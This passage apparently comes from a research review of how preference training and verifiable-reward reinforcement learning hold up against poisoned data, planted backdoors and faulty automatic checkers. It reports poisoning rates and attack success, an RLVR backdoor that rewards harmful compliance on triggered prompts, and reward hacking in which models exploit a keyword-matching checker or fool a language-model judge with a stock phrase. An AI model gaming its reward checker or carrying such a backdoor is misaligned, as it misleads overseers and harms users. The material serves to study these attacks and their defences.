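| 0.5% | none | DPO | near zero |
| none | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | near 100% |
| 2% | none | PPO | near zero |
| none | 5% | PPO | very low |
| 2% | 5% | PPO | high |

Before the last stage, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 in total, gave the attack a success rate of over 90%. Clean preference training therefore suppressed the backdoor without fully removing it, since a little more poison brought it back. Under a theorem about altered comparisons, only the second column would count as corruption.

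The fifth row seems to conflict with the 5% threshold that Rando and Tramèr found. Their models had also seen the poisoned examples during fine-tuning, although Rando and Tramèr state that the attack works without this. The models and triggers also differed between the experiments, so 5% is not a general safety limit.

Clean preference training does not always suppress a backdoor either. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on 10,000 mathematical examples lowered the success rate of an earlier attack on a 3-billion-parameter model, but left it above 50% and made the model worse at its task. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the pretraining data through every later training stage. In one test of a 4-billion-parameter model, attack success was 16.2% after fine-tuning, 16.4% after DPO and 12.5% after GRPO, though results varied widely between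 runs. Lai and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning strengthened a backdoor whose behaviour earned extra reward. Preference training for harmlessness penalises harmful answers, which may be why it worked well against the backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues.

### When a checker gives the reward

Replacing human annotators with automatic checkers removes the risk of a malicious annotator, but checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability p and rejects a right one with probability q, and its errors are otherwise random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. Learning slows but keeps its direction as long as this difference is positive. In one study, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on a mathematics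 test after the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that such training is robust to noise. It found correct answers in a dataset from earlier work whose answers were supposedly all wrong, and argues that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers. On data with labels that were actually wrong, two methods for stabilising training did no better than plain GRPO.

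An error that the model can learn to trigger is much worse. In a controlled test, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another model learned to fool a language-model judge by replacing 94% of its answers with a stock opening phrase. An ε theorem needs a limit on the share of false rewards that holds throughout training, but that share can start small and grow as the policy learns to exploit the flaw. Wei and colleagues' count includes changes the agent never encounters, and by that count C would be of order T. Gupta and Joshi list a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as the largest open problem.

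An attacker can also plant a backdoor without tampering with the checker. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 prompts, about 2% of the training set, in which the model could earn the reward for a correct answer only by also complying with a harmful request. The checker's verdicts were all correct, so the corruption would be zero under a theorem that measures it by the number of false rewards. With the trigger present, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.9% to 67.1% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and from 9.0% to 75.7% for Llama 3 with 8 billion. The attack also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters. The 200 prompts were enough regardless of the dataset's size, as Manoj and Blum's theorem for classifiers would suggest.

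Four defences lowered attack success by only about 10% on average. Two of them, CleanGen and CROW, worked much better against a backdoor planted in the 3-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning, cutting its success from 78.8% to 28.5% and 23.5% respectively. But the trigger is a long set of instructions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted filter could detect it more easily than a single word.

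Defences against faulty checkers have had more success in narrow tests. In one study, retraining a language-model judge on phrases known to fool it prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances. However, a new search found phrases that the retrained judge still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

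### How language models differ from games and robots

Short episodes make the theory fit better. Answering one prompt is a one-step problem if the whole answer counts as a single action, and nobody can falsify the transitions, because each new word is added to the text. If each word of a 200-word answer counted as a step, the factor H³ in the theorem of Mandal and colleagues would be eight million instead of 1. But a one-step problem has as many actions as there are possible answers, so bounds that grow with the number of actions, including Qin and Zhang's, are useless. Models that browse the web or write software over many steps don't have the advantage of short episodes.

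Pretraining gives the network useful features before it sees any comparisons, which makes it more practical to freeze them and train a linear model on top. It also provides a starting policy that produces good answers fairly often, which helps with coverage. But an attacker may have poisoned the data used to train the features and the starting policy. Pretraining also leaves rare harmful behaviours that reinforcement learning can amplify, and Guo and colleagues exploited this.

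The guarantees fit language models better when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is strong. At the exact optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a triggered prompt initially produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and poisoning raises the score of such answers by 1 relative to the rest. With β = 1, their share rises to about 0.3%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 96%. This calculation also applies to a neural network if training finds the optimum. However, it needs a limit on the error in the scores, and no theorem supplies one for a neural reward model. A strong penalty also restricts what the model can learn from honest feedback. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) set the penalty to zero in its experiments with random checker errors, so they do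 not show how much the penalty helps.

A learned reward makes the theory harder to apply, even though it seems to have protected the models of Rando and Tramèr. Mandal and colleagues have to control errors in both the reward model and the policy, and they need a coverage assumption for each. PPO also searches for high-scoring answers, including some unlike any in the comparisons. On those answers, a reward model that fits its data well may still be badly wrong. A small gap on ordinary prompts would still permit a backdoor, as in robots and games.
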